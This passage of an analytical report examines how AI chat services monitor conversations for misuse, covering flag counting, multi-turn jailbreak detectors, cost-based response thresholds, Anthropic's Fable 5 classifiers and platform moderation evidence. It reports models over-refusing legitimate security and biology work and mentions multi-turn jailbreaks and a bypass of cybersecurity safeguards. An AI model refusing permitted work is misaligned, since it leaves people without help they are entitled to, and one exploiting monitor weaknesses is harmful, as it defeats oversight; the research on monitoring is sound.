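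Requiring more flags doesn't help. At four flags, precision is still 9%, and no threshold can raise it above 9.1%, because the writers trigger flags at the same rate as the harmful users and outnumber them ten to one. A flag count can separate both groups from everyone else but not from each other.

The log-likelihood ratio does no better, because adding 3.69 for every flag assumes that each new flag in a harmless conversation is as unlikely as the first. Once the monitor has flagged a murder in chapter one of a crime novel, a flag in chapter two is to be expected. Fifteen flags on the novel are one piece of evidence, that the conversation is about murder, but the formula counts it fifteen times. The total can therefore seem to imply near certainty that the user is a killer, even when the user is ten times more likely to be a novelist.

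Evidence with a different cause from the flags does help. Suppose a second signal, such as a real person's name and workplace, turns up in 60% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the writers'. Finding it multiplies the odds of harm by 12, so the chance that a heavily flagged conversation is harmful rises from 9% to about 55%. One such signal raises that chance more than any number of further flags from the same classifier. Jane Doe's report in November was evidence of this kind, because whatever might have fooled the monitor in August could not have fooled her in the same way.

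A mistaken flag can also lead to more flags. If a service wrongly refuses a request, the user will often rephrase it, and the new wording will probably trigger the same detector. The later flags then seem to confirm the first, even though they result from it. Counting separate requests instead of separate messages would remove some of these repeats.

Overlapping scores are another source of false confirmation. If a monitor rescores the whole conversation at every turn, an alarming sentence at turn 7 also raises the scores at turns 8, 9 and 10, and a service that adds up those four scores counts the sentence four times. Qian and colleagues account for overlap in their bound on false alarms. The three averages in Persist-3 each span ten prompts but together cover only 12, and the bound treats them as about 11 observations rather than 30.

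Harmful conversations also differ in how often the monitor flags them, which reduces how many a flag count can catch. Suppose the monitor flags 40% of turns in half of the harmful conversations and none in the other half. The average is still 20%, but the three-flag rule now catches 498 of the 1,000 instead of 794. Requiring only one flag would catch just two more.

### Reading the whole conversation

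The other 500 include multi-turn attacks, in which no single message reveals the harmful aim. Averaging the turn scores won't find these conversations either. A weighted average can't be higher than the highest score, so if every turn is below the threshold, the average is too. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves this and proposes a sum instead. The sum starts with the score of the riskiest turn, then adds points for how persistently the risk recurs and how many categories of risk appear. The method uses text patterns and no language model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 ordinary chats.

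But the category bonus could backfire. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested a classifier on four-turn conversations in which an attacker pressed a medical chatbot for unsafe advice. By the fourth turn, the classifier still recognised nearly all the messages as risky but put half of them in the wrong category. Such errors would raise a score that rewards variety, overstating the danger. They would also spread the flags across categories, so a service that counts each category separately might never reach three in any of them.

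The alternative to all this arithmetic is a model that reads the conversation so far and estimates directly how likely it is to be harmful:

pₜ = P(harmful, given everything up to turn t)

The service acts when pₜ reaches a threshold. In the model that computes pₜ, a message's effect on pₜ can depend on the messages before it, which isn't possible when each message is scored separately and the scores are added.

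Mishra and colleagues unintentionally provide one of the better arguments for it. They began with a hand-built sum of three signals:

0.35 × topic drift + 0.45 × sensitive information disclosed + 0.20 × decline in refusals

In the paper's simulations, the sum stays below 0.09 for all 30 turns of the harmless conversation and climbs to 0.51 in the simulated attack. But the signal values being added were constructed by hand to illustrate the idea, so the simulations are no evidence that the sum works.

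The weighted sum performed poorly on actual text. For the experiment, 1,200 eight-turn conversations were generated from templates, half harmful and half harmless on matching topics, and 240 were held back for testing. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the weighted sum also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. This was partly because the harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing contained more recognisable names than the harmful ones about invented people, so the disclosure signal was higher for the harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, separated the two groups perfectly just by reading each transcript.

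Templates are easy to recognise, though, so the test on human writing matters more. It set 750 attacks written by people against 222 real harmless chats, each with three user messages. The weighted sum ranked them almost exactly backwards, at 0.063. CRA-Net, a small network that the researchers had trained on the generated conversations, scored 0.919. Of two general-purpose safety classifiers that read full transcripts, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695, after 0.996 on the generated text. (The paper also has Qwen3Guard flagging every harmless chat at the 90% setting, which is hard to reconcile with 0.997.)

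Even the good scores may be inflated. The attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so part of a classifier's score could come from differences between the collections. A classifier can also rank conversations well and still miss many attacks if its threshold is in the wrong place. At the threshold the researchers had chosen on generated conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the human attacks.

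Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler ran a larger test in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026). Their detector condenses each message into a summary, then searches for patterns across the summaries, going back to the exact words when necessary. They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 41.7% were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. When they replaced the second step with a plain average of the summaries, it caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%, so averaging causes problems with summaries as well as scores.

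Results from the comparison models suggest that access to the whole conversation is not enough by itself. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks when given only the last four messages, and 37.0% when it examined the entire conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. The two set-ups used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra history. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, did much better, catching 78.3% with false alarms on 5.8% of safe conversations. Zscaler's detector has less memory than its name suggests. It keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns as counted here, so by the end of the invented example it would have dropped the first eight turns.

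Test results like these look far better than results in service would, because attacks are much more common in the tests. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports 93.5% precision for a probe that judges whole conversations, on a test set of 364 conversations, half of them unsafe. The table applies the published rates to the invented service, where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
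|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 90.8% | 1.2% | 7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 2.8% | 3% |
| *Beyond Unsafe Detection* | 78.6% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.1% |

The order of the rows doesn't show which monitor is best, because Hu and colleagues deliberately included harmless conversations that look like attacks, while *Peak + Accumulation* took its harmless ones from ordinary traffic. The Zscaler detector might do better than 3% on everyday chats. But none of these figures is close to the 86% calculated by assuming that three flags were independent.

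Once the score takes in the history, the rule for combining scores seems to matter less. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested the plainest rule available, which raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold λ:

alarm by turn t if sₖ < λ for some k ≤ t

This is the any-flag rule again, except that they set λ by what happens over a whole conversation. They took n conversations known to be safe, found the share R(λ) in which the alarm would have gone off at any point, and chose the largest λ for which

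n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate they were willing to accept. The extra term is a penalty for small samples. With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, not one of the 99 may set off the alarm. To guarantee the 0.013% of the three-flag rule in this way, a service would need about 7,500 safe conversations at the very least.

They compared this rule with more elaborate monitors that build a sequential test from the same scores. On one dataset, made up of conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, one of the sequential monitors caught the most harmful conversations, but the single threshold was competitive and raised its alarms earlier. All the monitors stayed within the false alarm limit, and all caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. The researchers attributed the low catch rate to the quality of the score.

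At every turn, Schirmer and colleagues gave the classifier the whole conversation up to that point, so each score already reflected the history. Their result therefore doesn't show that per-turn flagging is better. A service can account for earlier turns in either the score or the flagging rule, and this evidence suggests that doing both adds little.

### Choosing the turn at which to step in

A monitor can be right about a conversation and still raise the alarm at the wrong time. Yan and colleagues treat earlier alarms as better and measure how many turns the alarm comes before the model's first harmful reply. Their monitor's lead was 1.11 turns on average, but it fell to 0.53 turns without a simulation step. The monitor runs this step when its running sum is close to the threshold. It simulates how the conversation might continue with typical attack messages and with harmless ones, and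 raises the alarm if the two continuations differ enough.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, would count some of those early alarms as errors. They define the right moment to block, t*, as the first turn at which the conversation, including the reply the model is about to send, gives a capable person enough to carry out the harmful aim. A monitor gets the full reward for blocking at t* or for leaving a harmless conversation alone. It is penalised for blocking after t*, never blocking a harmful conversation, or blocking a harmless one. Blocking a harmful conversation before t* carries a smaller penalty, which grows the earlier the monitor blocks. In one version, a monitor that blocks at turn 6 when t* is turn 8 gets a quarter of the full early penalty, because the user has already had three-quarters of the useful conversation.

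Their monitor, TurnGate, therefore reads the model's draft reply before the user does. Whether the same questions are dangerous can depend on whether the model has answered in generalities or is about to supply the missing detail, and a monitor that sees only the user's side can't distinguish these cases. To train and test TurnGate, they generated 8,000 harmful dialogues in chemistry and cybersecurity, with t* marked in each, and 8,000 harmless ones that share the technical vocabulary. The harmless dialogues are similar to the crime writer's, and training on them addresses the problem of shared causes at its source by teaching the monitor not to react to the vocabulary. The researchers report that TurnGate clearly outperformed earlier monitors at detecting harmful intent while rarely refusing harmless users. TurnGate's *Benign vs. Harmful Interactions* (2026) illustrates this with a chemistry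 conversation that the monitor allows to finish and another that it blocks at turn 4, though the developers picked both examples.

The two ideas of good timing suit different responses. If an alarm only prompts a more careful reply, it does little harm by coming a turn or two early, and the early warning gives the model time to change course. If it triggers a block, then on every turn between the alarm and t*, the service refuses someone it doesn't yet need to refuse. t* doesn't apply to a person in distress, whose danger doesn't depend on collecting the last missing fact, so a service that monitors for both misuse and distress needs a different stopping rule for each.

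### When one flag is enough

Adding up flags is meant for conversations where each turn gives only weak evidence. One flag is enough if a user names a victim and a date, or writes that they have just taken an overdose. Waiting for two more flags to improve precision would be indefensible in those cases.

Even weak evidence can justify an immediate response if the response barely inconveniences the user. In Sheoran and Hao's study, an attacker raised the medical chatbot's share of unsafe replies from 34.8% at the first turn to 78.8% at the fourth. They then had the classifier tag each message it flagged as risky, telling the chatbot what kind of risk to expect and how to behave. Unsafe replies at the fourth turn fell to 26.6%, even though the classifier was by then assigning the wrong category about half the time.

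The same classifier raised false alarms on 45 of 100 harmless prompts. A different model in the same role raised 16, but Sheoran and Hao did not test how many unsafe replies it would prevent. Both figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary patients, since the harmless prompts came from a set that people had written to look unsafe. Even so, the first classifier raises too many false alarms for its flags to be added up over a conversation. If it flagged 45% of harmless turns, 99.9% of harmless conversations would collect three flags within 20 turns. Its flags are reliable enough to make a reply more careful, but not to justify suspending anyone.

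Cumulative flagging works better when the response would affect the person and not just the reply, provided that the flags have different causes or the monitor can tell a novelist from someone who poses a threat. Without one of those conditions, a high count mostly identifies people who keep talking about the same dark subject. Per-turn flagging works better when a single message could do the damage or when the response has little downside. Most services will need both, using a single flag to adjust the next reply and accumulated evidence to decide anything more serious, with thresholds that depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

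The man who asked about the car park may never raise a flag, so it may not matter whether the threshold is one flag or three. Only a monitor that reads the whole conversation could connect his question with the hour of anger before it. That monitor would probably also flag a novelist drafting the same scene. If its precision is about 3%, as the Zscaler detector's would be at the invented service, about 97 of every 100 people it flags are harmless. A flag from it is enough reason for the model to withhold the time the car park empties and ask why he wants to know, but not nearly enough to call the police.

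## The cost of false alarms and the threshold for each response

The less a response burdens a harmless user, the weaker the evidence it needs. A designer can apply this principle by setting a separate threshold for each response.

Let p be the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful. C is the cost of responding to a harmless conversation, such as the user's lost time, work or trust. B is the net benefit of responding to a harmful one, meaning the harm prevented minus anything the response costs in that case. The service gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so a response is worth making when

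pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + B)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the same rule for doctors deciding whom to treat. The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh a missed case against a false alarm. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

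That man chooses for himself and suffers from either mistake, whereas a chat service chooses for its users. When the service suspects misuse, a false alarm harms the user but the protection goes to somebody else, so the service can easily set C too low.

Suppose fallback causes a loss of 1 when the user is harmless and a gain of 20 when the conversation is harmful, while ending the chat causes a loss of 10 or a gain of 30. The threshold for fallback is 1/21, or about 5%, and the threshold for ending the chat is 10/40, or 25%. The table gives the total gain or loss from applying each response to 100 flagged conversations.

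| Share that are harmful | Fallback | Ending the chat |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −37 | −880 |
| 9% | +89 | −640 |
| 30% | +530 | +200 |
| 60% | +1,160 | +1,400 |

The 9% row represents the pool of crime writers and harmful users that the three-flag rule produced. Fallback is worth using on that pool, but ending the chats would do far more harm than good. At 3%, even fallback would do more harm than good. A careful reply with a harm of 0.2 and a benefit of 10 would still be worth using, because its threshold would be only 2%.

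At 30%, ending the chat is better than doing nothing, but fallback is better still. The 25% threshold applies only when the alternative to ending the chat is no response. Compared with fallback, ending the chat loses 9 more on a false alarm and gains 10 more on a real one, so it is better only above 9/19, or 47%. A designer who compares each step of an escalation ladder with doing nothing will escalate too soon.

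### Turning a score into a probability

The rule works only with a real probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items to flag or pass, and all six were overconfident. Dividing each model's log-odds by a constant, called a temperature, reduced the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The temperature is chosen to make the model's confidence match its results on a separate set of examples.

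The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B needed a constant of 9, which lowers a score of 99% to 62%. But half the items in that test were harmful. At the invented service, where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.17% that the conversation is harmful, so a score of 99% would not justify even fallback.

The choice of monitor depends on the costs too. Hu compares monitors by their expected cost:

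(1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the base rate and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. By this measure, OLMo-2-7B is the best choice when harm is rare. It flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B, which flagged 18.6% of harmless items and missed 8.7% of harmful ones, is the best choice in most other conditions.

The comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. At a base rate of one in 1,000, flagging nothing does less harm than using either monitor until a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and by then Qwen is already better than OLMo. With these error rates, OLMo is not the best option at any base rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn avoid this omission by always including the options of treating everyone and treating no one.

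They also show why a designer shouldn't simply pick the most accurate cut-off. In data on 4,658 people from a long-running heart study, a cut-off of about 31% predicted risk maximised a standard measure of accuracy. As a doctor's own threshold moved away from 31%, using that cut-off soon became worse than treating everyone or no one.

### Severity, reversibility and catastrophe

A more severe harm raises B and lowers the threshold. If ending a chat prevented a harm ten times as bad, B would rise from 30 to 300 and the threshold would fall from 25% to about 3%. But B also depends on whether the response works. Closing the account of someone who can open another one prevents little, even when the threat is severe, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

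Responses that are hard to undo have a higher C. Suppose closing an account gains 40 when the user is dangerous. If the service restores wrongly closed accounts within a day, C might be 10 and the threshold 20%. If restoring them takes a month and the user loses a client in the meantime, C might be 60 and the threshold 60%. A service with fast appeals can therefore close accounts on weaker evidence.

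For a catastrophic harm, the rule can justify many false alarms. Suppose one session in 10 million belongs to someone planning a biological attack that would cost $50 billion, and fallback has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing it. B is then $5 million. If each needless fallback costs a harmless user $1, the threshold is about one in 5 million. A classifier that catches the attacker and flags 1% of all sessions raises about 100,000 false alarms for each attacker, far fewer than the roughly 5 million the threshold allows, so using it is still justified under the rule.

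This argument relies on the figure of one in 10,000, but nobody knows the true figure. If it is one in a million, B falls to $50,000 and the same classifier does more harm than good. The $1 cost is also doubtful, because some of the people the classifier delays may be developing vaccines. And the calculation supports only cheap responses. If the service closed an account at every flag, at a cost of $500 each, even a B of $5 million would not justify the closures.

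### Fable 5's biology classifiers

Anthropic applied this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". Blocked queries went to a less capable model. Anthropic's tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere. This matters for B because blocking information that anyone can look up does not prevent misuse.

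At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags and covers cybersecurity, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as biology, so false alarms about biology must have affected a smaller share of sessions.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the flags were distributed among users. A biology student could trigger a fallback in nearly every session, while a novelist could go without triggering any. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their prompts, and that the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, was 100%. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

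Anthropic's defense is that it would otherwise have held the model back from everyone for weeks or months while refining the classifiers. Compared with that, C was small, because a biologist sent to the older model was about as well off as before the launch. But the defense weakens over time, because going without the new model is a real loss once it has become the normal tool in other fields.

In August, with advice from internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

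The August announcement says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but doesn't give a miss rate from before or after the change. The 85% could therefore reflect a classifier that is better at telling requests apart, a higher threshold, or both. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at discerning subtle differences.

Patients, students and clinicians gained most from the revision. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. Some of this work is hard to tell apart from an attack by its content. Scientists developing the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

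Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks although it knows they are probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

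Anthropic also had to weigh false alarms against openness. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to people working on the development of advanced language models without telling them. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards can be narrower and so produce very few false positives, but called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff". Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company expected to need broader classifiers for a while.

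Some false alarms now also cost developers money. At launch, developers paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before any reply began (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the company now charges for such requests when a biology classifier blocks them, to disrupt coordinated attacks. It adds that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. This limits how many harmless users pay, but C is now slightly higher for those who do.

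### Measured thresholds in suicide prevention

The examples above use invented costs, but researchers have calculated thresholds for suicide prevention from measured costs. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) modelled two responses to a high risk score. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls costs $96 a year per patient and reduces suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioral therapy costs $1,088 and reduces them by 53%. The researchers counted a response as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of healthy life.

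Phone calls met that standard if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, and therapy met it if at least 1.7% would. Therapy costs eleven times as much as the calls, but its threshold is only about twice as high. This is because therapy prevents about three times as many attempts, and because both responses follow the same $76 evaluation, which narrows the difference in total cost.

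So a response can be worthwhile even when more than 99% of the people who receive it didn't need it. But the model includes money and, in one version, patients' time, but not the distress of being wrongly singled out or the trust a patient may lose. A follow-up call probably causes little distress or loss of trust, but the 0.8% figure can't be applied to a response that takes away someone's privacy or account.

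Other psychiatrists reject such scores altogether. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They would rather give every patient adequate care. Clinical guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise against using risk assessments to predict suicide, according to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*.

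A newer model has the same weaknesses. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* reports that flagging the 5% of patients at highest risk would catch 34% to 45% of later suicides, depending on the period. About 0.2% of the flagged patients died by suicide within a week and 1.6% within 180 days.

False positives are a weak objection to a phone call, given the thresholds that Ross and colleagues calculated, although *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians. The stronger objection is that most of the people who died had not been flagged and would have received no extra help. A chat service can address this by making the simplest support, such as a helpline number, easy for everyone to find, and using flags only for responses that it can't give to everyone.

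### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms repeatedly affect the same groups, because whatever causes one will cause more. A student who gets a weaker answer once loses a minute, but a toxicologist who gets one every day loses the use of the product. The average harm per conversation therefore understates the harm to people who are repeatedly and wrongly flagged.

Security staff, for example, use the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models released in 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for hardening a system against attack. These were refusals by the models themselves, not flags from a separate monitor, and newer models may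 do better.

Explaining the purpose made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers make the same claims, so there was some reason for the refusals. Still, a service can't reduce its false alarms just by inviting users to explain themselves. It has to be able to check the explanation, as Anthropic does in its verification programs for security and life-science professionals. Verification lowers the probability that the user is harmful without changing the threshold.

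Some people seem to trigger flags without asking for anything risky. The recruiter who says OpenAI closed an account over candidates' résumés also mentions a wave of similar closures. Forum posts like the recruiter's can alert a company to a problem, but they can't show how common it is, because people rarely post about accounts that stayed open or were rightly closed.

The evidence on dialect is better. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews studies in which classifiers labelled African American English offensive up to twice as often as other English. Part of the problem is the training data. Human labellers called a tweet offensive less often when researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

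The problem also affects requests to AI systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the filters that screen prompts for image generators. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than harmless prompts in standard American English. Deliberate typos did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the gap. The gap for Indian English was close to zero, so a test on one dialect is weak evidence about how a filter treats another.

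Differences between languages can be harder to see. Sabadin and colleagues ran five moderation systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages, using harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. They ran three of the systems outside their intended task, so the rates would differ in ordinary chats. These are the results for one of the three, the larger version of Qwen3Guard:

| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
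|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

Hindi speakers have the lowest false alarm rate, but the system flags hateful Hindi hardly more often than harmless Hindi. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 3.5 in English, 1.3 in Arabic and 1.15 in Hindi. If a service assumes that a flag means the same probability of harm in every language, it will take severe action against Arabic and Hindi speakers on almost no evidence. Raising the threshold for these speakers would spare harmless users but miss even more hate, so the service needs a better monitor for Arabic and Hindi.

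Monitors can also misread people who write about their sexuality. One harmless item in Hu's benchmark describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing, and two of the models flagged it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that three widely used safety classifiers agree to some extent with a blocklist of sexual words. Such blocklists are known to suppress harmless writing by queer people and sex educators. The agreement is a good reason to test whether the classifiers do the same, though it doesn't prove that they do.

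False alarms can stop people from confiding, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Someone who gets a cold response after a painful admission may never mention the subject again. The service's figures would then improve, because the monitor would no longer flag that person's messages about it.

### Acting early or waiting

The argument for acting early is that failing to act can lead to a death, whereas a service can reverse a needless fallback in seconds. A monitor that waits for strong evidence will also miss the people who never provide it, as the Raine case suggests.

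The best argument against acting early is that it changes what people do next. A restricted attacker learns what triggers the monitor or moves to a service without one, so B may be much smaller than it looked. A person in distress may stop talking, and then the service loses its chance to help. Small harms also add up when they fall on the same harmless people every day.

The argument for waiting is that severe responses need a lot of evidence, and evidence accumulates over time. In the pool where 9% of flagged chats are harmful, ending every chat would wrong about ten people for each harmful user it stopped. But waiting helps only if it brings new information before the harm is done, and further flags from the same classifier rarely provide any.

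A service can often avoid the choice by using a reversible response while it looks for better evidence. In the example, a probability of 9% justifies fallback. The service then checks for a second signal, such as a real person's name and workplace. If it finds one, the probability rises to about 55%, above the 47% at which ending the chat becomes better than fallback. If it doesn't, the probability drops to about 4%, just below the threshold for fallback, so the service should switch the user back to the original model.

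This works only if the temporary response reduces the danger. A less capable model may slow down an attacker, but it doesn't help someone who is suicidal. In that case, the service would have to do something else while it waits, such as showing a helpline and asking directly about the person's safety. The service also has to lift the restriction if the second signal doesn't appear. Otherwise, it would keep restricting the people in that pool who are harmless and show no such signal, about 86 of every 100, even though the evidence no longer supports suspecting them.

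## What warnings, strikes and bans have done on online platforms

The benefit of a response, B in the threshold rule, depends on what people do after receiving it. Social media companies have warned, suspended and banned people for much longer than AI companies have, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Prompts and warnings

In early 2021 Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. The prompt showed the reply again and let the user send, edit or delete it. The randomised test ran for six weeks with 219,052 users (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). Users eligible for the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group (5.80 each, against 6.20) and about as many replies overall.

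Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited the rest. The researchers labelled 100 of the edited replies and found that 37 had become less offensive, while in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so it may have missed some disguised insults, and the true reduction may be a little below 6.4%.

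The prompt also affected later behaviour. In the prompted group, 12.9% fewer people went on to write five or more offensive replies. People cancelled 11% of their replies the first time they saw the prompt, but a smaller share each time after that, even though Twitter showed it at most twice a day.

Warning people that they could lose their accounts had a similarly modest effect. For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues identified 4,327 Twitter users in the summer of 2020 who regularly used hateful language and followed someone Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned each user to receive one of six public warnings or none. On average, 7% of the users' tweets contained hateful language, and a single warning cut that share by about a tenth over the next week. The researchers found no effect over a month.

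The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers. An official warning might work better, or it might provoke more anger. The two versions that stressed the cost of a suspension had no clear effect on their own, although the differences between versions were small. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them, in which case a service may not need to threaten users.

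### Removing posts and explaining why

Facebook has used a classifier for violence and incitement that hides a comment when its score passes one threshold and deletes it when the score passes a higher one. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million comments from the summer of 2022 to compare users whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold with users whose comments scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so the study could attribute differences in their later behaviour to the deletion.

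In the week after deleting a first-time offender's comment, Facebook hid or deleted 0.12 fewer further comments per offender, compared with an average of about 0.23 for users just below the deletion threshold. That is a reduction of roughly half, and a clear reduction in rule-breaking remained after 28 days. These users also posted 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, against an average of 13, but that effect faded within the month.

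When Facebook deleted a comment, first-time offenders got only a warning, while users with a recent violation also lost the right to post for 24 hours. Later violations fell by about the same amount in both groups in the first week (0.12 and 0.11). The suspension may have added little, although a warning alone might have worked less well on repeat offenders. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on what its author did next. Facebook sent warnings only with deletions, so this fits the idea that people change their behavior when they know they have broken a rule. But hidden comments also had lower scores, which may also explain the difference. Hiding still reduced how many people saw the comments.

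Explaining the rule seems to help too. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteers moderate the forums. According to a summary by Katsaros and colleagues, users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. More recently, Liangfei Qiu and a coauthor found the same pattern among about 10,000 users in 40 forums, according to the UF Warrington College of Business. However, moderators choose when to explain, and may do so mostly for people who seem willing to learn.

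*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal notices that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further trouble after a notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a shared moderators' account, possibly because bots handle easier cases, such as formatting mistakes. The wording associated with better behaviour depended on the violation. Longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire in serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 language effects tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, so a designer should test any wording before relying on it.

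### Three strike systems

YouTube, Facebook and Microsoft's gaming service Xbox all increase penalties as a person's violations add up, but they start restricting people at very different points. The table shows YouTube's current rules, Facebook's rules after a February 2023 reform, and the rules Xbox introduced in August 2023.

| | YouTube | Facebook | Xbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any restriction | Usually one warning. It expires if the user takes a short course and doesn't break the same rule for 90 days | Warnings and explanations, typically for the first six violations | No warning stage |
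| Later penalties | First strike: no uploads for one week. Second: two weeks. Third: possible permanent removal | Posting restrictions from the seventh strike, rising from one day to 30 days at the tenth | One or two strikes: one-day suspension. Three: three days. Four: seven days. Five: two weeks. Six: three weeks. Eight: one year |
| Life of a strike | 90 days | One year | Six months |
| What skips the ladder | A single case of severe abuse | Serious violations such as terrorism or child exploitation | The most serious violations, including illegal activity |

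On Xbox, a single offence can earn several strikes. Press Start gives the examples of one strike for profanity and three for hate speech. Xbox (2023) says that its safety team reviews every report before penalising anyone, and that inaccurate reports lead to no penalty, however many arrive. Counting strikes therefore differs from counting a monitor's flags, because a person has confirmed each violation. A suspended player keeps single-player games and past purchases, so a mistaken suspension does less damage than losing the whole account would.

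Meta used to be quick to impose long penalties on Facebook users, such as a 30-day block on posting. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023), by Meta's head of content policy, explains why the company changed this. The blocks taught people little about the rules, and they fell on people who had made a mistake or whom Meta had misjudged, such as someone who jokes about being on the way to "kidnap" a friend for dinner. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had long complained that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque.

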